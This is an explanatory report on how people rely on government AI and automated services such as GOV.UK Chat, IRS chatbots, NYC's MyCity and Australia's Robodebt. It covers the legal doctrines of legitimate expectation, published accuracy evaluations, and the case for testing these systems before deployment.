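# Public reliance on government AI services and the duties it creates before deployment

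## What does it mean to rely on a government AI service?

Governments use computer systems to answer the public's questions, work out what people owe or are due, and choose whom to investigate. People rely on these systems when they act on the output because it comes from an official source, for example by spending a payment, letting a deadline pass or settling a debt. Courts in the UK, India and the EU protect this reliance in some circumstances when the official source turns out to be wrong. It is much less settled whether the same law also requires an agency to test a system before launch, tell the public how it works and keep human help available.

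Suppose a parent in England receives universal credit, the UK benefit for people on low incomes, and her award includes an amount for her 17-year-old son while he is in full-time education. He has just started an apprenticeship, so she asks GOV.UK Chat, the AI chatbot that the government launched in its mobile app in May 2026, whether that amount continues. It answers yes, which is wrong because an apprenticeship does not count as full-time education for this purpose. She spends the money on the household. Eighteen months later the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, writes to ask for all of it back.

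The parent is invented, but nearly all of this has happened to someone who was advised by human officials instead of a chatbot. K, a single mother caring for two disabled sons, asked DWP staff at least three times whether she should be getting money for a son on an apprenticeship, and they said yes each time. She then learned that she owed £8,623.20. DWP apologised and accepted that she had done nothing wrong, but still decided to recover the money, according to *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) by Public Law Project, the charity that acted for her. Deductions would have started at a little over £50 a month, and at that rate the debt could have taken about fourteen years to clear.

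DWP could do this because Parliament changed the rules when it introduced universal credit. Every overpayment of the benefit is now potentially recoverable, whoever caused it, as Williams explains in *Overpayments and ‘legitimate expectation’*, an article for welfare advisers. A tribunal judge thought K had taken all reasonable steps, but the judge had no power to cancel the debt. The Upper Tribunal has since confirmed, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025), that tribunals cannot stop recovery on the ground that the department made a mistake. K had to go to the High Court, where Mrs Justice Steyn held in February 2023 that DWP could not fairly go back on what its staff had told K.

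K had given DWP all the relevant facts, and at least twice staff had checked internally before reassuring her. The hypothetical parent typed one general question into software that has no access to her file. It is unclear how far a court would treat the two women alike.

### Information, calculation and selection

Some automated government services are not AI in the current sense. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, uses the term *automated decision-making* for two kinds of technology. One is software that follows fixed "if A, then B" instructions, such as a program that checks whether a pensioner qualifies for help with electricity bills. The other is AI, which finds its own patterns in large amounts of data. For the people affected, what a system does often matters more than which kind of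 technology it uses. Some systems give information, some calculate entitlements or issue decisions, and some pick out people for investigation.

Chatbots belong to the information group. GOV.UK Chat draws on more than 80,000 pages of published guidance. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that its developers instruct the underlying language model to answer only from that guidance and to give a "partial" answer where no complete one exists. The tax authority, HMRC, runs a separate digital assistant that takes questions on topics including claiming and stopping Child Benefit. A person relies on a system like this by acting on its reply or, just as often, by not doing something because of it, such as sending a form or declaring some income.

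The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on tax for people with little money, tested GOV.UK Chat on tax questions in May 2026 and published the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Its testers asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The reply began with "No", but repayment is due when total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent would have to repay it. The reply later suggested checking one's income against the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading at the first line. Another reply said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, and learning this after transferring the house is of little use.

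Official messages differ on who should bear that risk. The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers" and presented the tool as an alternative to calling a helpline. But GOV.UK's terms, as quoted in Taxation's *Help yourself* (April 2021), offered no guarantee of accuracy and told readers to get professional advice before acting on the content. LITRG reminds users that they remain responsible for getting their tax right, and the consumer organisation Which? warns that someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Some of the legal argument depends on whether a reasonable person would have taken in the government's invitation to rely on the service or its disclaimer.

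Claimants can rely on a system that calculates or decides without asking it a question. Software works out each monthly universal credit award, and people rely on it by budgeting around the sum that arrives. They come to treat the payment as a statement that they are entitled to it. K could also point to her payments, because DWP went on paying after she had raised the apprenticeship, and Williams lists that among the facts that made her belief reasonable. People rely on an automated debt letter when they pay on the assumption that the agency has calculated the debt correctly.

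Errors in an automated government service can come from the rules it applies. In *Johnson*, a 2020 Court of Appeal case that Sales discusses, the software correctly applied regulations that counted all pay received within a monthly period. A wage paid early because of a weekend could therefore put two salaries into one month and sharply cut the benefit. The government argued that automated calculation across millions of claims required the rule, but the court found the rule irrational.

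Selection systems send their output to an official, and the person concerned usually never sees it. Sales's lecture to government lawyers, *AI and Public Law* (2025), gave two British examples: a Home Office "visa streaming" tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications, and a DWP algorithm for deciding which universal credit claims to investigate. A claimant whom such a tool flags cannot rely on it in the way K relied on her answers, since nobody has told her anything. At most she relies on the agency to choose fairly, so a law about promises has little to apply to. The official acts on the score, and Sales is concerned that officials may do so unthinkingly. The same claimant can also face quite different risks within one benefit, because DWP has used software both to calculate universal credit and to select claims for scrutiny.

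People often have no choice but to rely on a government AI service. A universal credit claimant cannot choose a different system to calculate her award. Chatbot users have more choice in principle, since the government has promised to keep helplines for those who need them. But HMRC's assistant offers a transfer to an adviser only if one is available, and HMRC records that users can move from the assistant to a human webchat only on some lines of business. Sales warns that a chatbot can create an illusion of responsiveness, and that vulnerable users suffer most when it misleads them or fails to pass on a complex case. K's claim was strong partly because she kept going back to staff who could look at her file. Someone who cannot reach a person depends more on the automated answer and has less chance of building up a similar record of contact.

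### The legal vocabulary

*Judicial review* is the court procedure in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* page, such a case concerns how the body reached its decision, not whether the conclusion was right. An agency that loses may therefore be able to make the same decision again if it follows the proper process. A successful claim like K's goes further and stops the agency from doing what it had planned.

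An agency acts *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", when it does something the law gives it no power to do. This matters for reliance because an official can easily promise something the agency has no power to give. According to *Stuck at a Crossroad*, an article on the English doctrine, a promise outside the powers of the public body as a whole cannot create an expectation that English courts will protect. K avoided this obstacle because DWP could choose whether to recover the money. She did not ask for further payments that the regulations ruled out.

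A *representation* is a statement by a public body to a person about what it will do or what the person is entitled to. DWP staff made one when they told K that her award was correct. A representation or a public body's conduct can create a *legitimate expectation*, meaning one that a court will protect. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide to administrative law for civil servants, gives the example of a body that has always consulted people before a certain type of decision, so that they expect it to consult them again.

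That example concerns a *procedural* expectation, an expectation of a fair process. A *substantive* expectation is an expectation of the benefit itself. *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* discusses *Niazi*, in which the Home Secretary ended a discretionary compensation scheme for victims of miscarriages of justice without consultation. A claim that the minister should have consulted first rests on a procedural expectation, while a claim that the scheme must go on paying rests on a substantive one. Enforcing a substantive expectation is a much bigger step for a court, because it limits what government may decide. K's expectation was substantive, because she wanted to keep the money.

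*Detrimental reliance* means acting on an agency's representation in a way that leaves one worse off if the agency withdraws it. HMRC's *ADML1300*, a page of the tax authority's internal manual, also counts holding back from an action, and it requires real harm or loss, not just disappointment. K had relied to her detriment by spending the money and by passing up steps that might have entitled her to it, such as getting her son to switch courses.

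*Promissory estoppel*, a related rule that developed in disputes between private parties, stops someone from going back on a promise that another person has acted on. Suppose a state government promises a tax holiday to any firm that builds a factory in a poor district, then withdraws it once the factory is built. Indian courts apply promissory estoppel against the state in such disputes, whereas a claimant in England would normally argue legitimate expectation.

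*Pre-deployment assurance*, a term from engineering and audit, is evidence gathered before launch that a system is lawful, accurate and safe enough for its use. It might be test results on realistic questions, a lawyer's review of the rules in the code, or a trial with claimants.

"Assurance" can mean a promise to a person or evidence about a system. Lawyers use it in the first sense. When Williams writes of DWP assurances, he means what officials told K, and EU judges ask whether an authority gave someone "precise assurances". Software testers use it in the second sense when they say that a system has passed assurance. An agency can provide either kind without the other. From here on, "representation" means the statement to a person and "assurance" means the evidence about a system, except in quotations of the EU test.

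### Remedies after harm and checks before it

K won, but her victory helped few others in her position. According to figures Public Law Project took from the judgment, DWP recorded 337,000 universal credit overpayments caused by official error in 2020/21 and waived about ten. To get her case before a judge, K needed written records, an advice centre, lawyers and persistence. Anyone bringing an expectation claim must also discover that the representation was wrong, which usually happens when the demand for repayment arrives.

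Automation widens this gap. Sales observes that administrative law is mainly concerned with justice for the individual, while a mistake in an algorithm can quickly repeat across many cases. The Administrative Court has no formal process for examining together all the claims that stem from one faulty system. Claimants normally have at most three months to bring a case, which is little time to work out what went wrong in software they cannot inspect.

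Testing before launch lets an agency fix the system before its errors lead to disputes. If testers find that a chatbot misstates the apprenticeship rule, the agency can correct the reply for every parent who would have asked, including those who would never have sued. But testing does not compensate anyone, and it will not find every error. The government itself puts GOV.UK Chat's accuracy at 90%. An agency that tests well will still need a way to put things right for people harmed by the remaining errors.

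Remedy and prevention overlap somewhat, because a judgment about past conduct shapes what agencies do next. Sales calls the common law "Janus-faced" because it looks both backward and forward in this way. K's case led DWP to rewrite its guidance on waiving debts. The judge also held that DWP had failed to consider how its waiver policy affected disabled people, and so had breached the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public bodies to have due regard to discrimination and equality. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the same duty because the force had not satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias.

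So a court can require a public body to check a system. But the obligation in *Bridges* came from the Equality Act and did not depend on anyone having relied on anything. Anyone arguing that reliance itself creates a duty to test has to explain how a doctrine that starts from one statement to one person could apply to a system that has not yet made a statement to anybody.

Those who make that argument often cite two welfare scandals, neither of which involved a chatbot. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts as if people had earned the same amount in every reporting period, and the government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, according to figures Sales cites. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used statistical risk scoring to select childcare benefit claims for checks. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, which fails the same way each time, so a lawyer who reads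 it carefully can find the fault before anyone runs it. A language model has no single rule to read. Its replies vary with the wording of the question, and testers can only sample them.

Robodebt is good evidence that a government will launch an unlawful system and keep it running, but not of how often a chatbot misleads people. The risk scoring in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is technically closer to modern machine learning, but its output went to officials, not to parents asking for guidance. Applying either scandal to today's AI requires an argument about whether a check before launch would have caught the particular fault, and whether the people it affected had somewhere to go for help.

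## How much do people use these services, and how often are the answers wrong?

The UK government tested GOV.UK Chat with the public for about eighteen months before launching it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built the chatbot, reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. Its accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Interpreting the 90% score requires knowing how the chatbot works and how GDS marked its answers.

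### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looks up relevant text and a language model, currently one of Anthropic's Claude models, writes an answer from it. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* describes the steps. The developers first split the guidance into short sections, each labelled with the page and headings it came from. When someone types a message, a filter blocks inappropriate requests, and the model classifies the message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.

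When the software can answer a question, it searches for sections with a similar meaning, even if they use different words, and ranks current and authoritative pages higher. The model writes a reply from the best matches and cites them. A second filter checks the reply before the user sees it.

Mistakes can occur at any of these steps. For the parent in the previous section, whose son has started an apprenticeship, the search might return the general page on extra amounts for children but miss the section on apprenticeships. The model could then write a fluent but wrong answer while following its instruction to use only official guidance.

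### What the 90% counts

In GDS's first pilot, which began in 2024, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In its second, in 2025, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app.

The developers judge each version of the system on six criteria. An answer should keep to the guidance the search retrieved (*groundedness*), address the question (*relevance and answer rate*), get every fact right (*factual accuracy*) and include all the necessary details (*factual completeness*). The system should also behave consistently (*reliability*) and avoid inappropriate replies (*reputational safety*).

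Reviewers scored 1,084 answers from the website pilot by hand, about one for every 22 questions asked. In the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions. GDS also uses a second language model to score answers automatically, and it does not say how much of the 90% comes from each method. The sampling error for a 90% score on 1,084 answers is only about two points either way, so the marking standard matters more than the sample size.

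Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK sets for its published pages. GDS says answers often fail because they cover only part of a question. The remaining 10% therefore includes both false and incomplete answers, and GDS does not say how many there are of each.

An incomplete answer can do as much damage as a false one. If the chatbot told the parent that her extra amount continues while her son is in full-time education but left out the rule on apprenticeships, the answer would be true, but she would probably still spend the money.

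The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the answers it gives, then out of every 100 of these questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. A refusal is inconvenient, but safer than a wrong answer because the person knows to look elsewhere.

### One answer in ten

GDS switched the chatbot on for app users on 26 March 2026 without publicising it, and announced it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot performed as well as it had in the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Those people were a small share of the app's registered users, who numbered 563,000 by the week of the launch, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

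If all 15,000 questions were within scope, the chatbot gave roughly 1,300 flawed answers before the official launch, or about 27 a day. The government hopes people will use it far more. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and officials think the chatbot could handle up to half of them. If it answered 50,000 questions a day at the same error rate, it would give between 4,000 and 5,000 flawed answers daily.

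These figures do not estimate how many people are harmed. Some flawed answers leave out a detail that does not affect the person asking, and some users follow the link and find the mistake.

The figure could also understate the risk for some people. It is an average across all topics, while demand is strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits, where a mistake can easily cost money. An assessor could also mark an answer as correct when it is wrong for the person who asked, for example because a parent described a son as "in education" without mentioning his apprenticeship.

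It is also unclear whether the chatbot is better or worse than the helpline it is meant to relieve. GDS found that the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants, but did not publish a comparison with human staff. Human staff make mistakes too, as K found, but they can look at a claimant's file. Some pilot users told GDS that they wanted to speak to an adviser with that access, which the chatbot does not offer.

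### Independent tests

Outside researchers have mostly tested the underlying language models, not GOV.UK Chat itself. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 questions with reference answers. The questions were phrased like those people ask when seeking advice online. The researchers then asked each of 11 models up to 7,355 of the questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

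Their scoring method breaks each reply into separate claims. *Precision* is the share of those claims that the reference answer supports. *Recall* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. For example, if the reference answer has five facts and a model makes eight claims, four of which are supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62.

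Average scores ran from 0.75 to 0.87 when the models were given no example answers first. The typical answer scored higher than these averages. GPT-5.2, for example, had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of its answers were very poor. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the time, so a user would mostly get good answers but would sometimes get a bad one without warning.

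The scores are probably too high. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest average, made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. A strict marker would have marked many of those claims as unsupported, but the marker was a small language model and the score stayed high. The test is also weak evidence of how well a system would do if it looked up the guidance before replying.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions drawn from 576 official pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question had eight options, and a model scored only if it picked every correct option and no wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right and the weakest got 45%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. The volunteers came from the researchers'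 own networks and were probably more careful than a claimant in a hurry, so their score shows what a patient reader can find on the pages.

The researchers then looked for the cause of each wrong answer. In 34.5% of failures the model had not searched at all, and in 37.6% it had searched but missed the right page. When they gave a model the right page and asked again, it repeated fewer than one in twenty of its mistakes. This supports the design of GOV.UK Chat, which looks up official guidance instead of relying on the model's memory. Its remaining errors may come from search failures, which GDS's developers accept still happen in some unusual cases. The models did worse on local questions (57% on average) than on national ones (66%), which is a concern for councils that want their own chatbot.

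Restricting a chatbot to approved pages has a drawback. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured it on an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

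Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they reviewed. However, the web version addressed the question 91.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the archive version. The archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and did not cover recent events, which the model's answers usually acknowledged instead of including invented information. Where the archive did cover the question, reviewers found the two versions about equally accurate. GOV.UK Chat has a much larger and more current archive, so it can answer more questions while using only sources that the government controls.

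Listing approved websites in the model's instructions raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%, so an agency that wants answers based on its own guidance has to restrict what the system can search.

### Chatbots outside the UK

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested it in 2024. It answered incorrectly that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. A business that followed this advice would have broken the law, though these examples do not show how often the chatbot was wrong.

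The city kept the chatbot running but added a warning not to treat its replies as legal advice, corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), a founder of the company that helped build the chatbot had described the city's approach during development as "How do we get to yes?" In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the wider MyCity project poorly and spent $100 million on it.

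The largest figures for use come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax authority. Its 11 voice bots and two chatbots handled over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many of these sessions are probably routine, since the bots deal with matters such as refund status, balances due and payment plans. Liu and colleagues report a total of over 70 million interactions with chatbots at the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

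An agency may not know how well its tools work even when many people use them. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the IRS had expanded its chat tools for people with unpaid tax or missing returns without ever assessing their accuracy or effectiveness. The auditors found 29 chatbot replies that did not give enough information and 44 questions or keywords that the chatbot did not recognise. The agency's own statistics were also unreliable, showing one employee handling 603 live chats at once when the system allows three. Because the chatbot gives pre-written replies, the IRS could have checked every one before launch.

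Local services can be much smaller. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, found that Atlanta's chatbot for reporting problems such as potholes handled 2.58% of requests in 2024, or about 1,069 a month. The chatbot matched keywords, and one resident had to report a broken sidewalk as a street problem to get a case opened.

India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot answers farmers' questions about a government income support scheme in several Indian languages. The benchmarks are a poor guide to its accuracy because CitizenQuery covers only UK guidance and CIVI's questions are only in English. Einarsson and colleagues note that models still do better on the same task in English than in Icelandic, and a farmer asking in a language with little online text may likewise get worse answers than one asking in English.

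### Do people check the answers?

People in the UK tend to trust what chatbots tell them about public services. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those asked about this topic, 70.8% trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat, including 23.5% who trusted it very much. They trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, and newspapers, television and social media less.

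The survey probably overstates the general population's trust. Its respondents came from an online panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Regular users were much more likely to trust the answers. But the questions were about AI chatbots in general, and people might trust one with a government logo more.

People may trust an answer and still check it, and there is little direct evidence of how often they act on one without checking. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) explains that new users of GOV.UK Chat see a message that AI can make mistakes and that they should check the sources. GDS's accounts of the pilots do not include how many users opened the sources. They do report that answers helped people decide what to do next and saved some of them a call to a helpline, which would have been one way to find a mistake. In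 the app pilot, 73% of users who answered a survey found the chatbot useful, but only 45 people appear to have answered.

Evidence from ordinary web searches suggests that many people will not check the answers. Majithia and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study which found that Google users click on links less often when an AI summary appears. The answers may also give readers little reason to check, since in the Icelandic study, web answers that relied on a flagged source scored about as well as the others on language and on how well they addressed the question.

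## What went wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme?

Robodebt left members of the public to check the government's figures. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia used a partly automated system to look for people it might have overpaid in welfare benefits, sometimes years earlier. The system estimated what each person had earned, and the government asked them to prove the estimate wrong. If they did not, it treated any resulting overpayment as a debt.

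Under the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved the first settlement of a class action over Robodebt.

### How the system produced a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, which set the payment accordingly. The tax office held a different kind of record, in which employers stated how much they had paid a worker over a whole year or part of one. Robodebt compared the two records in these steps:

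1. The system took the person's total pay from the tax record and divided it equally among the fortnights it covered, usually the 26 in a year.
2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
3. If the average was higher, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income information.
4. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system recalculated each benefit payment as though the average were real pay. It treated the excess as a debt and sent a demand.
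5. The government could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and could add a penalty.

An invented example shows the fault. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. She earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. In this example, recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that cuts the payment by 50 cents. Because she earned nothing while on the benefit, she received the right amount and owes nothing.

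Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, when she earned nothing. It cuts the benefit by half of A$850, or A$425, and calculates that she should have received only A$175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$5,525.

Another woman who claimed for the same 13 fortnights but hid earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year would owe exactly A$5,525. Averaging cannot distinguish her from the honest claimant because they earned the same amount over the year. It can also miss real overpayments. Someone who secretly earned A$500 a fortnight while on the benefit, and nothing for the rest of the year, would owe A$2,275, but averaging would put the debt at A$650.

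Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, which people who need benefits often do not have. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to errors because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and does not match the academic year.

### Deanna Amato's A$1.48

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), signed by lawyers for both parties, describes the case of Deanna Amato, a student who had worked for a café. Tax data showed that the café paid her A$24,811 in the year to June 2012. The department divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. It used that figure in place of the earnings she had reported while receiving a student benefit between March and June 2012, calculated that she owed A$2,924.28, and added a penalty of A$291.10.

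By this stage a human officer reviewed each case in which the person had not replied. The officer in Amato's case left two phone messages, on 27 and 28 February 2018, and decided to raise the debt less than an hour after the second. Official instructions barred officers from using the income a person had originally reported unless they could verify it in a conversation, so the review repeated the averaging without checking whether it was accurate.

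The department had written to an address Amato had left in 2014, and in September 2018 it took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019. When she phoned to ask about it, an officer found a separate mistake about the date her payments began and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but left the averaging in place.

She sued in June 2019. A month later the department used its legal powers to get records from her employer and bank, which it could have done before it demanded any money. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 across two others.

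### Five years of warnings

Before the scheme began, government lawyers questioned whether averaging was lawful. In late 2014, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, proposed averaging to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS's in-house lawyers advised that the legislation was based on actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. Its policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, uncovered this history, and *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the commission's account at length.

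Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, also had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). Jason Ryman, a director, shared her concern but felt pressed for time.

In February 2015 DHS told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop it further. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

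By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing public criticism for inaccurate debts, and some critics questioned whether it was lawful. DHS paused it in January 2017 while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was consistent with legislation and policy, and the scheme resumed.

The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on misleading information. DSS gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice and said it concerned a different proposal, an explanation the Royal Commission found plainly false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, found that Serena Wilson, then a DSS deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

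The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. As Murphy points out, the government could have followed those decisions, or appealed and let a court settle the question. It did neither, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

### Court cases, compensation and findings of corruption

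In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Information Age (2019) reports that the announcement came a week before the court orders in Amato's case. On 27 November the government consented to a declaration that her debt was invalid. The orders, as quoted by The Canberra Times, recorded "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

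A consent order binds only the parties to one case, but a class action in the name of Katherine Prygodicz had already begun. In 2020 the government promised to cancel all debts based on averaging and refund what it had collected. It then settled the class action for A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time it had kept their money. When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

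The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two class members challenged the 2021 settlement, arguing the documents supported a claim for *misfeasance in public office*. This civil wrong requires an official to have known, or been reckless about, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it would probably cause. Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026. He thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were plain, but he was assessing a settlement, so no court has ruled on the claim.

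Up to A$475 million of the new money is for compensation. People from whom the government collected unlawful debts can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who had nothing collected can receive A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with a larger loss can instead ask for an individual assessment, which can take account of psychiatric illness. Close relatives can also claim if they became ill because of a death to which a Robodebt contributed. The administrator expects to finish the individual payments by July 2028.

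The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so about A$1 billion of it appears to be money the government claimed but never collected.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that two of the six people it investigated, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer either person to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence for a criminal case.

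The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that the NACC investigation clears him of misleading Cabinet. However, the NACC had a narrower task than the Royal Commission, as it had to decide only whether his conduct was corrupt.

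### Why reliance gave people no claim

People relied on the government twice. While on benefits, they reported their earnings and spent the payments Centrelink calculated from those reports. Years later, many also trusted the debt notices and paid. Few could easily have challenged the notices, because the government often wanted payslips or bank statements that were several years old.

K, the universal credit claimant, won in England because the court protected her substantive expectation of keeping the money. Australian courts require officials to follow a fair procedure, but they will not order an agency to deliver a result just because it led someone to expect it.

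Australia's highest court, the High Court, took that position in *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990). New South Wales had replaced one of its courts, and a former magistrate wanted the government to consider him for the new one under an earlier policy that favoured existing magistrates. The government had since decided to make him compete with other candidates, and the majority refused to hold it to the old policy. Justice Brennan reasoned that judges decide the legal limits of an official's power, while the official alone decides the merits of a decision within those limits.

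In *Lam* (2003), immigration officials were considering whether to cancel a prisoner's visa and wrote that they wished to contact the woman caring for his children, but never did. The High Court found no unfairness because he had lost no opportunity to put his case, and several judges doubted that Australian law should adopt the English approach to promised benefits. In *Pintarich* (2018), the Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision that bound the tax office.

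A Robodebt recipient could therefore have used an expectation to get a better procedure, such as a letter to the right address and a fresh decision, but not to stop the government from recovering the money.

The debts themselves were unlawful, so most victims did not have to prove that an official had promised them anything. The class action relied mainly on *unjust enrichment*, the rule that someone who has received money without a legal basis must return it. In 2021 the court declared that a debt was invalid if the government had based it only on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person's pay was steady.

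Australian law's lack of protection for expectations matters more to people who really had been overpaid. About 202,000 of the 648,000 class members received nothing from the 2021 settlement, largely because the government had worked out their final debts from payslips and bank statements. Some may have reported their income wrongly, and English law would probably not help them either, because K's case depended on her having disclosed everything. But people who reported correctly and spent an overpayment that Centrelink caused could not use K's argument in Australia.

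The class action also claimed that the government had been negligent in raising the debts. Murphy called it self-evident that the government should have confirmed its legal basis before demanding money, but doubted that it owed recipients a *duty of care*, the legal obligation that a negligence claim requires. The settlement left this undecided. If no such duty exists, people harmed by an agency's faulty system could not rely on misfeasance instead when the agency was merely careless, because carelessness alone does not amount to misfeasance.

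### Which checks would have exposed the fault?

A short legal review was enough to raise the alarm, and DSS's lawyers had done one about eight months before the scheme started.

A test on past cases would have shown how much the fault mattered. According to the facts agreed for the Federal Court of Australia, DHS's computer system had a screen that held earnings already verified with employers or from payslips. DHS could have run the averaging calculation on a sample of those files and counted how often it produced a debt that the verified earnings did not support. DHS would have found even a few cases like Amato's hard to explain.

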